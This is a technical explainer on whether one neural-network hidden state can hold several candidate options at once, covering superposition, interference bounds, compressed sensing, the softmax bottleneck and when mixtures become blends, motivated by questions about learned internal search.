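# Whether one neural activation vector can hold several candidate options at once

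## What does it mean for one activation vector to hold several options?

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. A list inside the network is called an activation vector, or hidden state, and its dimension is how many numbers it contains. A network that chooses a chess move, the next word of a sentence or a plan usually has several alternatives, called options. It is an open question whether one hidden state can hold several options at the same time and keep them distinct enough for later layers to compare.

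An ordinary chess program stores each candidate move and its score in a separate place in memory, where a programmer can find them. Neural networks mostly lack such separate places and instead represent options as patterns over one shared set of numbers. Two options in the same hidden state therefore usually overlap, and researchers have to work out whether the state contains two options, one, or an average that is neither.

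### Why search needs candidates

The question matters most to people who want to know whether a trained network searches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Search in this sense requires generating candidates and scoring each one.

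The definition concerns what happens inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; the human who designed it did. Similarly, a network could produce good moves from many learned rules of thumb, and its moves alone would not show whether it had searched. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that does search by predicting the outcomes of potential plans and picking those with the desired result. They also cite TreeQN, an agent with a built-in tree search. The designers of such an agent know where its candidates are represented. If a network learns to search by itself, nobody knows this in advance, and it is hard to check whether the network searches without first specifying what would count as several candidates being present.

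This is one definition among several. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger said that optimization is notoriously hard to define, and mentioned Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has goals if treating it as having goals predicts what it does. That kind of definition doesn't require finding candidates inside the system. Even on the internal definition, a system can search without holding two options in one vector, because it can go through them one by one and store the best so far. Holding several options in one hidden state would therefore be one way to supply the candidates, but the system would still need to score them.

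### Hidden states, features and readouts

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector at each token position. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own result:

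$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{(what layer } \ell \text{ computes from } h^{(\ell-1)}).$$

Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers apply a nonlinear function at each position separately. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so sums form easily. If one layer writes a vector for option A and a later layer writes a vector for option B, the stream contains A plus B, whether or not later layers can separate them.

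Researchers describe what such a sum contains in terms of features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a property with its own direction in activation space. When several features are active with strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the hidden state is the weighted sum $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues settle for a property of the input that most humans would recognise, such as "this text is in French". That definition doesn't suit options well, because "the knight move is under consideration" is a fact about the network's computation and may be true of one network but not another given the same input. To include options, "feature" has to cover properties of the computation as well.

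The simplest way to recover a feature is a linear readout: choose a fixed vector $v$, called a probe, multiply its entries with the matching entries of the hidden state, and add up the products. This is the inner product $v \cdot h$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the result into three parts:

$$v \cdot h = (v \cdot w_i)\, f_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (v \cdot w_j)\, f_j \;+\; v \cdot \xi.$$

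The first part is the signal from the feature the probe is meant to find. The second is interference, the contribution of other active features whose directions overlap with the probe. The third comes from $\xi$, which is whatever the sum of features leaves out.

### Two options in four dimensions

Take a hidden state with four dimensions and give options A and B the directions

$$a = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5), \qquad b = (0.5,\ -0.7,\ 0.5,\ -0.1).$$

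Both vectors have length 1. Their inner product is 0.1, so they are almost orthogonal (orthogonal vectors are at right angles and have an inner product of zero). With both options active at strength 1, the hidden state is

$$h = a + b = (1.0,\ -0.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.4).$$

None of these four numbers belongs to A or B alone, but the inner product of $h$ with either $a$ or $b$ is 1.1. The correct value is 1 in both cases, and the extra 0.1 is interference. Suppose the network can also represent a third option, C, with direction $c = (-0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Even when C is inactive, its readout, the inner product of $h$ with $c$, is 0.3 because $c$ overlaps with $b$. A rule that counts an option as present when its readout exceeds 0.5 still gets all three right.

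Unequal strengths can make the readouts ambiguous. If A is active at 0.2 and B at 1, the hidden state is $(0.6, -0.6, 0.6, 0)$, and the readouts are 0.3 for A, 1.02 for B and 0.3 for C. A, which is active, therefore cannot be distinguished from C, which is not. A probe for A that is orthogonal to both $b$ and $c$, instead of pointing along $a$, solves this problem. With suitable scaling, it returns exactly 0.2 here and 0 whenever A is absent. Four dimensions have room for such a probe when there are three options, but that room runs out as the number of options grows. The statement "the vector holds A and B" is therefore incomplete without specifying which other options the network can represent, how strong each active one is, and what kind of readout is allowed.

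### Two meanings of superposition

The literature uses the word superposition for two different things, and only one of them is the sum in the example.

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They demonstrate this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features are active most of the time, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When the features are sparse (each is rarely active), it stores more of them in overlapping directions and uses a nonlinear step to filter out small amounts of interference. Superposition in this sense concerns $m$, the number of features the network can represent across all its inputs.

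The other use comes from a family of methods that compute with very long vectors, often called vector symbolic architectures. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) describes how such a system adds the vectors of several symbols into one and recovers each symbol by measuring how similar the sum is to that symbol's vector. The sum loses some information, but the system can apply an operation once to the whole sum instead of once to every symbol, which would make such sums attractive for search. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) uses vectors with 10,000 components and spreads every item evenly over all of them, so that any part of the vector represents the same thing as the whole, only less precisely. The relevant quantity in this use is $k$, the number of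 items active at one moment.

The clearest way to distinguish the two is to use *superposition* only for the large repertoire and *superposed state* for a sum of simultaneously active items. Neither implies the other. Three options on three orthogonal axes, all active, make a superposed state without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example that shows how superposition can work without a superposed state. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, with the first pointing along $+1$ and the second along $-1$, so the hidden state is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ for the first feature and the positive part of $-h$ for the second is right when at most one feature is active. When both are active, $h$ is zero and the decoder outputs 0 for both. If each feature is active independently with probability $p$, the decoder accounts for a fraction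 $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01.

Suppose the two features are "turning left is an option" and "turning right is an option". This network stores both almost perfectly by the usual measure, but its hidden state is blank when both turns are options, which is the only case where there is a choice to make.

That example is artificial, but it exaggerates a real tendency. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, where one feature is active and must not be confused with another, from simultaneous interference, where both are active and both must be detected. Toy models tolerate a good deal of alternating interference but tend to avoid the simultaneous kind. Features that never occur together, such as particular two-word phrases, suit superposition best. Options under comparison do occur together, so finding that a network packs thousands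 of features into a few hundred dimensions is weak evidence that it can hold two rival options at once. The same tendency might also help. If training steers features that often co-occur away from overlapping directions, options that a network regularly compares could end up easier to separate than most pairs. Toy models make this plausible but don't establish it for large networks.

In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) describes how representing more distinct items leaves, to some extent, less capacity for representing several at once. If every coloured shape has its own neuron, the network can represent any set of them, such as a red circle and a blue square together. Four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, enough for sixteen coloured shapes, but if each pattern stands for a single object, none are left for pairs. In general, $m$ on-off units can represent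 about $m$ features that combine freely, or exponentially many items that don't combine. Sparse codes lie between these extremes, representing a fairly large number of items but only limited combinations of them.

### Distributed codes

People often confuse a third notion, the distributed code, with these two. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the classic definition, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items. Recent papers treat the ideas as closely related. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents the behaviour it explains in artificial networks as the analogue of distributed representation in brains, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls superposition a subtype of distributed representation.

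In 1991, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished at least three uses of the word "distributed", according to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*. A representation may be merely extended, meaning it uses many units for each item. It may be coarse-coded, with units that respond broadly and overlap in what they respond to, so that only their joint activity is precise. Or it may be superposed, meaning different items use the same resources. Van Gelder thought only superposition was strong enough to define a distinct kind of representation, and he added that it comes in degrees and depends on how one measures resources.

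Extension, the spreading of a feature across several neurons, does little to answer whether one vector can hold several options. If two features sit on two separate neurons, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes them "distributed", because each neuron now responds to both. But Shi and colleagues point out that the two directions are still orthogonal and that rotating back restores the original code.

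Van Gelder's superposed sense is closer, though it too covers more than a superposed state. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), describes a single point that represents many contents simultaneously, which sounds like the sum of $a$ and $b$. But his 1991 formulation also counts items stored as different patterns over the same units, and those patterns may be mutually exclusive. Hinton and colleagues noted that if "chimpanzee" and "onion" are alternative patterns over one set of units, it becomes hard to represent chimpanzees and onions at the same time, so they gave each role in the sentence a separate group of units. A code can therefore be fully distributed and hold only one item at a time.

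### Four claims about options in a vector

A network must meet four conditions to search using a superposed state, and an experiment usually provides evidence about one or two of them.

The options must be *present*, meaning that the hidden state carries information about each of them, so that some decoder does better with the state than without it. This requirement is easy to meet. Olah notes that a linear probe for "red" would succeed on a code with one neuron for every coloured shape, although that code has no feature for red. Similarly, a probe for "the knight move is an option" might succeed because the hidden state encodes the board position and the probe computes the move from it.

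The options must be *separable*, meaning that a decoder can recover each one while the others are active. In the four-dimensional example, A was present at strength 0.2 in either case, and whether it was separable from an absent C depended on the probe. Failure with one type of decoder is only weak evidence that the options are inseparable. For the two features in one dimension, the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance, however rare the features are, while the nonlinear decoder explains nearly all of it. If no decoder can recover the options individually and the network cannot use them individually, the mixture is a blend.

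Each option must be *individually evaluated*. An evaluation is a quantity that measures how good one option is and can influence the choice. In the example, the strengths 0.2 and 1 might be evaluations, or they might reflect how recently some layer wrote each option into the stream; the vector alone doesn't show which. If the evaluations have their own directions, the vector is a sum of two options and two scores, and something in the encoding must also specify which score goes with which option. This is the binding problem, which Hinton and colleagues encountered in 1986 with the coordinates of two dots.

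The network must also *use* the options. If an experimenter removes one option from the hidden state, or lowers only that option's evaluation, the choice should shift accordingly. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and three of the four claims here have close counterparts on it: presence corresponds to their lowest level, separability to accessibility by a stated class of decoder, and use to what they call causal deployment. The scale has no level for individual evaluation because it grades features one at a time, and individual evaluation concerns a relation between two features. They also warn that meeting one level doesn't always imply meeting the one below. A later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately, so an outside probe's accuracy in recovering an option, even if perfect, doesn't show whether that option affects the choice.

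## How many options fit before interference makes them unreadable?

The four-dimensional example held two options with little trouble. A language model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so it should have room for many more, and how many depends on how fast interference builds up. Write $d$ for the number of dimensions, and keep $m$ for the features the network can represent and $k$ for those active at one moment. If $S$ is the set of active features and every direction $w_j$ has length 1, reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives

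$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \in S,\ j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Inactive features have strength 0, so they add nothing to it, however many the network can represent.

### Why the active features matter more than the stored ones

Shi and colleagues give a small example of this. Three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −0.5. The decoder takes the inner product of each direction with the hidden state and replaces negative values with zero. With one feature active at strength 1, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the decoder correctly returns 1, 0 and 0. With two features active at that strength, it returns only 0.5 for each of them. With all three active, the directions cancel and the hidden state is zero, the same as when none are active. Only $k$ differs between these cases, since the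 number of dimensions and the number of stored features stay fixed.

A high-dimensional space has room for a large repertoire of options because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a squared overlap of $1/d$ on average, because the squares of a unit vector's $d$ components add up to 1. At $d = 4{,}096$ the typical overlap is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016. The interference on one probe is a sum of such overlaps. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of terms. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this interference as of order $\sqrt{k/d}$ for $k$ terms.

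The repertoire size $m$ matters only because a network with $m$ features has $m$ readouts that can go wrong. The largest of $m$ random errors is about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ times a typical one, which is 4.3 times for 10,000 features and 5.3 times for a million. This hundredfold increase in repertoire size therefore raises the largest error about as much as having 50% more features active at once.

### How much width k active features need

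Three mathematical results give the vector width needed to keep the options readable. They differ in the kind of readout they allow and in whether that readout must work for every combination of active features or only for most.

The most generous result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs signals with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. As Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate it, a width of

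$$d = O\!\left(k \log \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

is enough to recover every combination of $k$ features exactly, given suitable directions. (The $O$ means "at most some constant times".) The decoder has to know all $m$ directions. Many different sets of strengths would add up to the same hidden state, and the decoder picks the set whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With enough width, that set is the true one.

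No single inner product can do this. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) discusses several nonlinear decoders, including a simpler related method called matching pursuit, which illustrates what the extra computation can achieve. In the four-dimensional example, a weak A and an absent C both had a readout of 0.3, while B had 1.02. Matching pursuit starts with the largest readout, subtracts 1.02 times B's direction from the hidden state, and computes the readouts again. A's is now 0.198 and C's is −0.006. A transformer would probably need several layers for such a procedure. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of this general kind, but nobody has shown to what extent language models do so.

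A layer that reads by inner products alone has a harder job. Garg and colleagues ask how wide the hidden state must be for one fixed set of linear readouts to recover every feature to within an error $\varepsilon$, for every combination of at most $k$ active features with strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, they prove that the answer lies between order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k^2 \log m.$$

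Leaving logarithms aside, ten times as many active features need about a hundred times the width.

The proof that $k^2 \log m$ is enough uses random directions. Give every component of every direction the value $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ by coin flip. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that every overlap stays below $\mu$, except with probability $\delta$, once

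$$d = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(2 \ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If every overlap is below $\mu$, the total interference from $k$ active features is less than $k\mu$, even when all their contributions have the same sign. Choosing $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ keeps the error below $\varepsilon$, and substituting this value into the formula gives the $k^2$.

The proof that roughly this much is also necessary must cover every possible choice of directions and probes. It uses a table of inner products, with one row per probe and one column per feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. The rank of the table (the number of independent rows) is at most $d$. The mathematician Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if $d$ is too small, some off-diagonal entry exceeds $\varepsilon/k$,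 and the same holds inside any group of about $m/(4k+1)$ features.

Every such group contains an interfering pair, so by Turán's theorem, a graph that links all interfering pairs must have many links. Some probe must therefore respond to at least $2k$ other features by more than $\varepsilon/k$ each. At least $k$ of these responses have the same sign. Activating only $k$ features whose responses share that sign gives an error above $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the assumption that every combination works.

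Garg and colleagues show that the nonlinear step in an ordinary network layer doesn't change the order of the required width. The same lower bound holds even if features are simply on or off and each readout only has to land on the correct side of a threshold. A bias followed by an increasing activation function amounts to a threshold of this kind.

Vompa weakens the demand instead of changing the readout. Fix one combination of $k$ features in advance, draw all the directions at random, and ask for a high probability that every readout is accurate. Without other noise, a sufficient width is

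$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate. This is of order $k \log m$, so the square has gone. The difference comes from how the interference terms add. Random signs make $k$ terms add up to about $\sqrt{k}$ times a typical one, and keeping $\sqrt{k/d}$ below a fixed error needs $d$ proportional to $k$. An adversary who chooses the combination can line the signs up, so that the total grows with $k$ itself, and then $d$ has to grow with $k^2$.

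### A worked example

Take a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions and a repertoire of 10,000 features. Every active feature has strength 1, every readout should be off by less than 0.5, so that a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 sorts active from inactive, and the permitted failure rate is 1%. Vompa's bound gives

$$k \leq \frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{2 \ln(2m/\delta)} = \frac{4{,}096 \times 0.25}{2 \times 14.51} \approx 35.3,$$

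so 35 active features fit. To check this, put $k = 35$ back in. The typical interference is $\sqrt{35}/64 \approx 0.092$, which makes an error of 0.5 more than five times the typical size. The tail bound behind Vompa's formula puts the chance of such an error at about 9 in 10 million for one readout, and at 0.9% for all 10,000 together. At $k = 36$ the total is 1.3%, above the limit. The bound is slightly cautious. Vompa also gives a normal-distribution approximation, which closely matched simulated failure rates when failures were rare, and under it the limit rises to 42.

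Garg and colleagues' formula for random directions provides a guarantee that covers every combination of active features. With the same numbers, it gives a largest overlap of $\mu \approx 0.106$. Four active features interfere by at most $4 \times 0.106 = 0.42$, but five could reach 0.53, so the guarantee holds for up to four active features.

Random directions can do only slightly better than this argument guarantees. Among 10,000 of them, the ten that overlap most positively with a given probe have an average overlap of about 0.053. If only those ten are active, the probe reads 0.53, and its feature appears to be present when it is absent.

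The gap between 4 and 35 therefore exists because bad combinations are rare. There are about $10^{100}$ ways to choose 35 features out of 10,000. At most 1% of these combinations fail, averaged over random sets of directions, but that could still be about $10^{98}$ combinations.

The same formulas show which quantity costs most. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Setting | Active features, a given combination with 99% probability | Active features, every combination |
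|---|---|---|
| As above | 35 | 4 |
| Repertoire of 1,000,000 features | 26 | 3 |
| 8,192 dimensions | 70 | 6 |
| Half the permitted error reserved for other noise | 8 | 2 |
| Permitted error 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The row on noise covers the part of the hidden state that the sum of features doesn't capture. It is pessimistic because it reserves a fixed share of the allowed error for noise, even when the noise is small. Vompa notes that in practice only the combined error has to stay within the limit.

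The last row is more worrying for search. An error below 0.5 is small enough to tell whether an option is present, but evaluations are graded, so comparing them requires more precision. Suppose two features encode their options' evaluations as strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, while 33 other features are active at strength 1. The typical error in the difference between the two readouts is $\sqrt{66}/64 \approx 0.13$, larger than the true difference of 0.1. A network that compared the plain readouts would rank the worse option first about 22% of the time. A hidden state can therefore hold 35 features whose presence is easy to detect but whose strengths are too noisy to rank reliably when they are this close.

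Linear reading also leaves much of the vector's capacity unused. Specifying one combination out of $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits, or 0.08 bits per dimension. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* puts the maximum for sums of random code vectors at about 0.5 bits per neuron. That maximum allows some readouts to be wrong, which probably explains part of the gap.

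### When one option takes five features

So far we have treated each option as a single feature, which is probably too simple. A candidate chess move might consist of a piece, a starting square, a destination, a captured piece and an evaluation. If each of these is a separate feature at full strength, 35 active features make seven options. The guarantee that holds for every combination covers only four features, one fewer than a single move needs.

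Seven is also an upper estimate, because the hidden state has to represent more than the options. If the position, the player to move and other context take up 20 active features, 15 remain, enough for three options. Sharing features between options saves space, as with two moves of the same knight. But then the sum contains one knight, two destinations and two evaluations, which brings back the binding problem.

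A network could instead give every complete move its own feature. This requires a much larger repertoire of features, but only slightly reduces how many can be active at once. With a million such features, 26 could be active together, so by this count the vector could hold 26 whole options instead of seven. However, some earlier layer would have to compute all those features.

### Why computing on options costs more than storing them

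In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study networks that take in superposed features and compute new ones. Their main test case is a list of pairwise ANDs, each active when two particular inputs are both active. An example is "this piece can move, and that square is free." For a broad class of such problems, they prove that a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ features. If only a few features are active at a time, the number of neurons needed just to represent them can be as small as the logarithm of the number of features.

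The bound comes from counting parameters. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of $m'$ ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, and there are so many possible lists that the weights must contain at least order $m' \log m'$ bits. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights. If the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are both fixed, $n^2$ must be at least of order $m' \log m'$, so $m'$ can be at most of order $n^2 / \log n$. The argument doesn't depend on the activation function, how the neurons connect, or interference. It applies even if only two inputs are ever active, and a version of it still holds when the network may make some errors.

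For $n = 4{,}096$, $n^2/\log n$ is about 2 million, though the theorem leaves a constant factor open. A million dedicated move features is therefore close to the most one such layer could compute, if the moves depend on the position as arbitrarily as the lists in the proof. Chess moves have much regular structure, so computing these features could take less of the layer's capacity.

Adler and Shavit (ICLR 2026) also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit, with order $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. It computes the ANDs without error, so such layers can be stacked without accumulating noise. But it assumes that the number of active inputs is a small constant. Allowing $v$ active inputs multiplies the complexity by order $v\,2^v \log m$, and the factor $v\,2^v$ is already 896 at $v = 7$. This increase applies to their construction and doesn't prove that every network would need it.

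*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a scheme that uses fewer neurons for a special case. Each neuron checks whether at least two inputs from a random subset are active, and averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B gives the AND of A and B. This yields all of the roughly $m^2/2$ pairwise ANDs of $m$ inputs from about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, as long as few inputs are active. The number of ANDs is far above $n^2/\log n$, but the two results are consistent because "all pairs" is a single fixed list, so the network's weights don't have to store a choice of list. The readouts pick out each particular pair, and the neuron count doesn't include their weights.

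Reading an AND from a superposed state takes more width than reading one feature. A probe for "A and B" is the sum of the probes for A and for B, so it picks up the interference of both, and it must separate a score of 2 (both active) from a score of 1 (one active). Li and colleagues calculate the exact widths for reading all pairwise ANDs with random directions and one threshold per pair. When $k$ is tiny compared with $m$, the width is between 2 and 16 times $k \log m$, depending on whether the threshold is fixed at 1.5 or optimised and on how errors are counted. Keeping the expected number of errors near zero takes more width than getting every output right with high probability, because pairs share features, so a rare unlucky case produces many errors at once.

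Their most favourable formula gives a required width of about 5,300 for 35 active features out of 10,000. This figure is rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of large $k$ and $m$. It suggests that 4,096 dimensions are too few for a single layer to read every pair of features reliably, though they were enough to read 35 features one by one.

### What changes when options resemble each other

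Vompa's figure of 35 assumes that the directions are random and independent, and that which features are active, and how strongly, doesn't depend on those directions. It also assumes a known dictionary, where whoever reads the vector has the correct direction for every feature. Later layers could learn suitable readouts during training, but a researcher has to estimate the directions, for instance with a sparse autoencoder.

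Rival options are a poor fit for these assumptions. Because they answer the same question, they tend to be similar, and a trained network may well give similar things similar directions. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) measured the overlaps between token vectors in dozens of open language models. In many models, unrelated tokens were nearly orthogonal, but variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", which might compete to come next, formed clusters with much larger overlaps. In another group of models, the average similarity between tokens was well above zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9.

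Overlaps that are all positive add up rather than cancel. If every pair of options overlaps by 0.1, six active options raise the readout of an absent seventh to 0.6, past the threshold of 0.5. If two options overlap by 0.9, activating one makes the other look present.

Better probes can remove some of this interference. Garg and colleagues construct a code in which all the feature directions nearly coincide, yet linear readouts still work at a width of order $k^2 \log m$. Each direction consists of a large part that all features share and a small part of its own, and the probes ignore the shared part. This requires longer vectors, because if directions and probes must both have length 1, features can be read with little error only when their directions are almost orthogonal.

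For two unit-length options with an overlap of 0.9, the shortest probe that reads one at strength 1 and the other at 0 has length $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.3$. This length multiplies the interference from everything else by 2.3. With such probes, only six features can be active at the same width, error and failure rate that allowed 35.

Similarity sometimes helps. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together, so their overlap strengthens a correct reading of each. Overlap stops helping when the task is to notice that one of the two is missing, as in "Christmas in July", and choosing between options requires such distinctions.

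Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared 40 published matrices of feature directions, each with a random matrix of the same shape. Of the 40, 24 came from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the MLP layers of one language model. Under the best linear readout, the average squared interference was only 0.6% to 20% higher in the published matrices than in the random ones.

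The worst case worsened more. For each matrix, Borobia and colleagues calculated a number of active features at which, for at least one feature, every linear readout with a threshold is certain to fail on some combination of the others. The real matrices reached that point at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than their random counterparts. When the language model behind an autoencoder had random weights instead of trained ones, the average interference fell almost to the random level in all ten layers they compared. The extra overlap therefore seems to come from what the model had learned, although the comparison used only one small model.

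Average interference can be low even when some options are impossible to tell apart. Borobia and colleagues describe a code that repeats the same set of orthogonal directions several times, so some features share a direction. Its average interference is the lowest possible for its size, but if two options share a direction, no decoder, linear or otherwise, can tell which is active.

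## When is a mixture several options, and when is it only a blend?

Options can have clearly different directions and still become indistinguishable once they are mixed. Suppose a network codes four directions of travel as unit vectors in a plane:

$$\text{north} = (0, 1), \quad \text{south} = (0, -1), \quad \text{east} = (1, 0), \quad \text{west} = (-1, 0).$$

Suppose a two-dimensional vector represents north as $(0, 1)$, south as $(0, -1)$, east as $(1, 0)$ and west as $(-1, 0)$. Each is easy to read on its own, but the average of north and south is $(0, 0)$, and so is the average of east and west. A later layer that receives $(0, 0)$ cannot recover which pair produced it, or whether there were any options at all. Unequal weights don't help much. North at 0.7 and south at 0.3 give $(0, 0.4)$, which is also what north alone gives at strength 0.4. The average of north and east is $(0.5, 0.5)$,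 which points northeast, so if northeast is itself an option, the mixture looks like a weak version of it. These mixtures are all blends, and no decoder can recover the original options from them, because different sets of options produce exactly the same vector.

### When a mixture has only one decomposition

Giving each option its own dimension fixes this problem. If north is $(1,0,0,0)$, south is $(0,1,0,0)$ and so on, the average of north and south is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$, and the average of east and west is $(0, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$.

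Decompositions can be unique even with fewer dimensions than options. Every mixture of at most $k$ options has a single decomposition into at most $k$ options exactly when any $2k$ direction vectors in the repertoire are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose two different mixtures of at most $k$ options gave the same hidden state. Subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero, with weights that are not all zero, and linear independence rules that out. Conversely, if some $2k$ directions are dependent, such a sum exists, and moving half of its terms to the other side gives two sets of $k$ options with the same sum. In the plane, for example, north + south − east − west = 0, so uniqueness fails for $k = 2$.

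The condition allows for negative strengths, but a weaker one is enough if strengths can only be positive. For example, four vectors pointing from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners are linearly dependent, as any four vectors in three dimensions are, yet a positive mixture of any two of them always differs from a positive mixture of any other pair.

The condition is easy to meet because randomly drawn directions satisfy it with probability 1 once the vector has $2k$ dimensions, the minimum required. A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions could therefore hold any combination of up to 2,048 features with a unique decomposition. In the earlier example, simple linear readouts could recover only 35 features, or four if they had to work for every combination. The limit here is higher because uniqueness assumes a noiseless vector and a decoder with unlimited time. Near that limit, a tiny disturbance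 could turn one combination into another, and finding the right one might mean trying an enormous number of sets. So failing the condition proves that some mixtures are blends, but meeting it doesn't show that a network can separate its mixtures.

A unique decomposition also doesn't show how many times an item occurs. *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* discusses the sentence "The little star's beside a big star". Adding the vector for "star" to itself doubles the vector, which represents one stronger star, not two. Similarly, two plans that open with the same move would leave that move at double strength, and a later layer couldn't distinguish this from one plan written more strongly. To solve this, Gayler multiplies each star's vector, component by component, with a vector for its size. The two products are dissimilar enough to remain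 distinct when added, though simple versions of this code can still pair attributes with the wrong items.

### A limit on what one output vector can express

Real language models have something very like the compass problem at their last step. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, consider a sentence about a jester who has to choose whether to bow first to a woman or to a king. The sentence breaks off just before it names the jester's choice, so the next word should be "woman" or "king". A model such as GPT-2 scores each word $x$ by the inner product of the final hidden state $h$ with a fixed vector $w_x$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Word vectors tend to form parallelograms, with woman + king roughly equal to queen + man. If the relation is exact, then for every possible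 $h$,

$$h \cdot w_{\text{woman}} + h \cdot w_{\text{king}} = h \cdot w_{\text{queen}} + h \cdot w_{\text{man}}.$$

If "woman" and "king" both scored higher than "queen" and "man", the left side would be larger than the right. Therefore, no hidden state can make "woman" and "king" the top two words.

Chang and McCallum prove more generally that if the vectors of a set of words are linearly dependent and all lie on one side of a plane through the origin, there is a subset of those words that no hidden state can rank highest with positive scores. Three words on a line are a simple example, because the middle word's score always lies between the other two scores.

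In practice such relations hold only approximately, a case covered by a second theorem. If the woman–king relation is off by an error vector shorter than 0.01 and the hidden state has length at most 20, the model still can't score "woman" and "king" at 0.3 or more while keeping "queen" and "man" below 0.2. The small error could in principle let a model rank the words correctly, but Chang and McCallum found that GPT-2 sometimes ranks "queen" or "man" too high.

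This limit differs from the one that *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) derived and *MultiHashFormer* (2026) derives again for current language models. In the older result, the true log-probabilities form a table with a row for each context and a column for each word. If the table's rank exceeds $d + 1$, a model of width $d$ must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context. A wide enough hidden state removes that obstacle but not the parallelogram.

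The limit in both results comes from reading the hidden state with one fixed vector per word, so neither shows that the hidden state lacks the two options. An alternative called a mixture of softmaxes projects the same hidden state to several vectors, computes a distribution from each, and averages the distributions. One vector can then lie near "king" and another near "woman". Chang and McCallum point out that the projections are fixed and the vectors can't all move freely from one context to the next. Their design therefore also uses hidden states from neighbouring positions and layers, and it improved GPT-2's predictions about twice as much as the ordinary mixture did.

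### Mixtures that a network cannot take apart

Conversely, an outside observer can sometimes recover the parts when the network itself cannot. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which every unit is either $+1$ or $-1$ and is connected to all the others. The connections store a set of patterns. Each unit repeatedly takes the sign of its total input, and the network usually settles from a partial cue into the nearest stored pattern.

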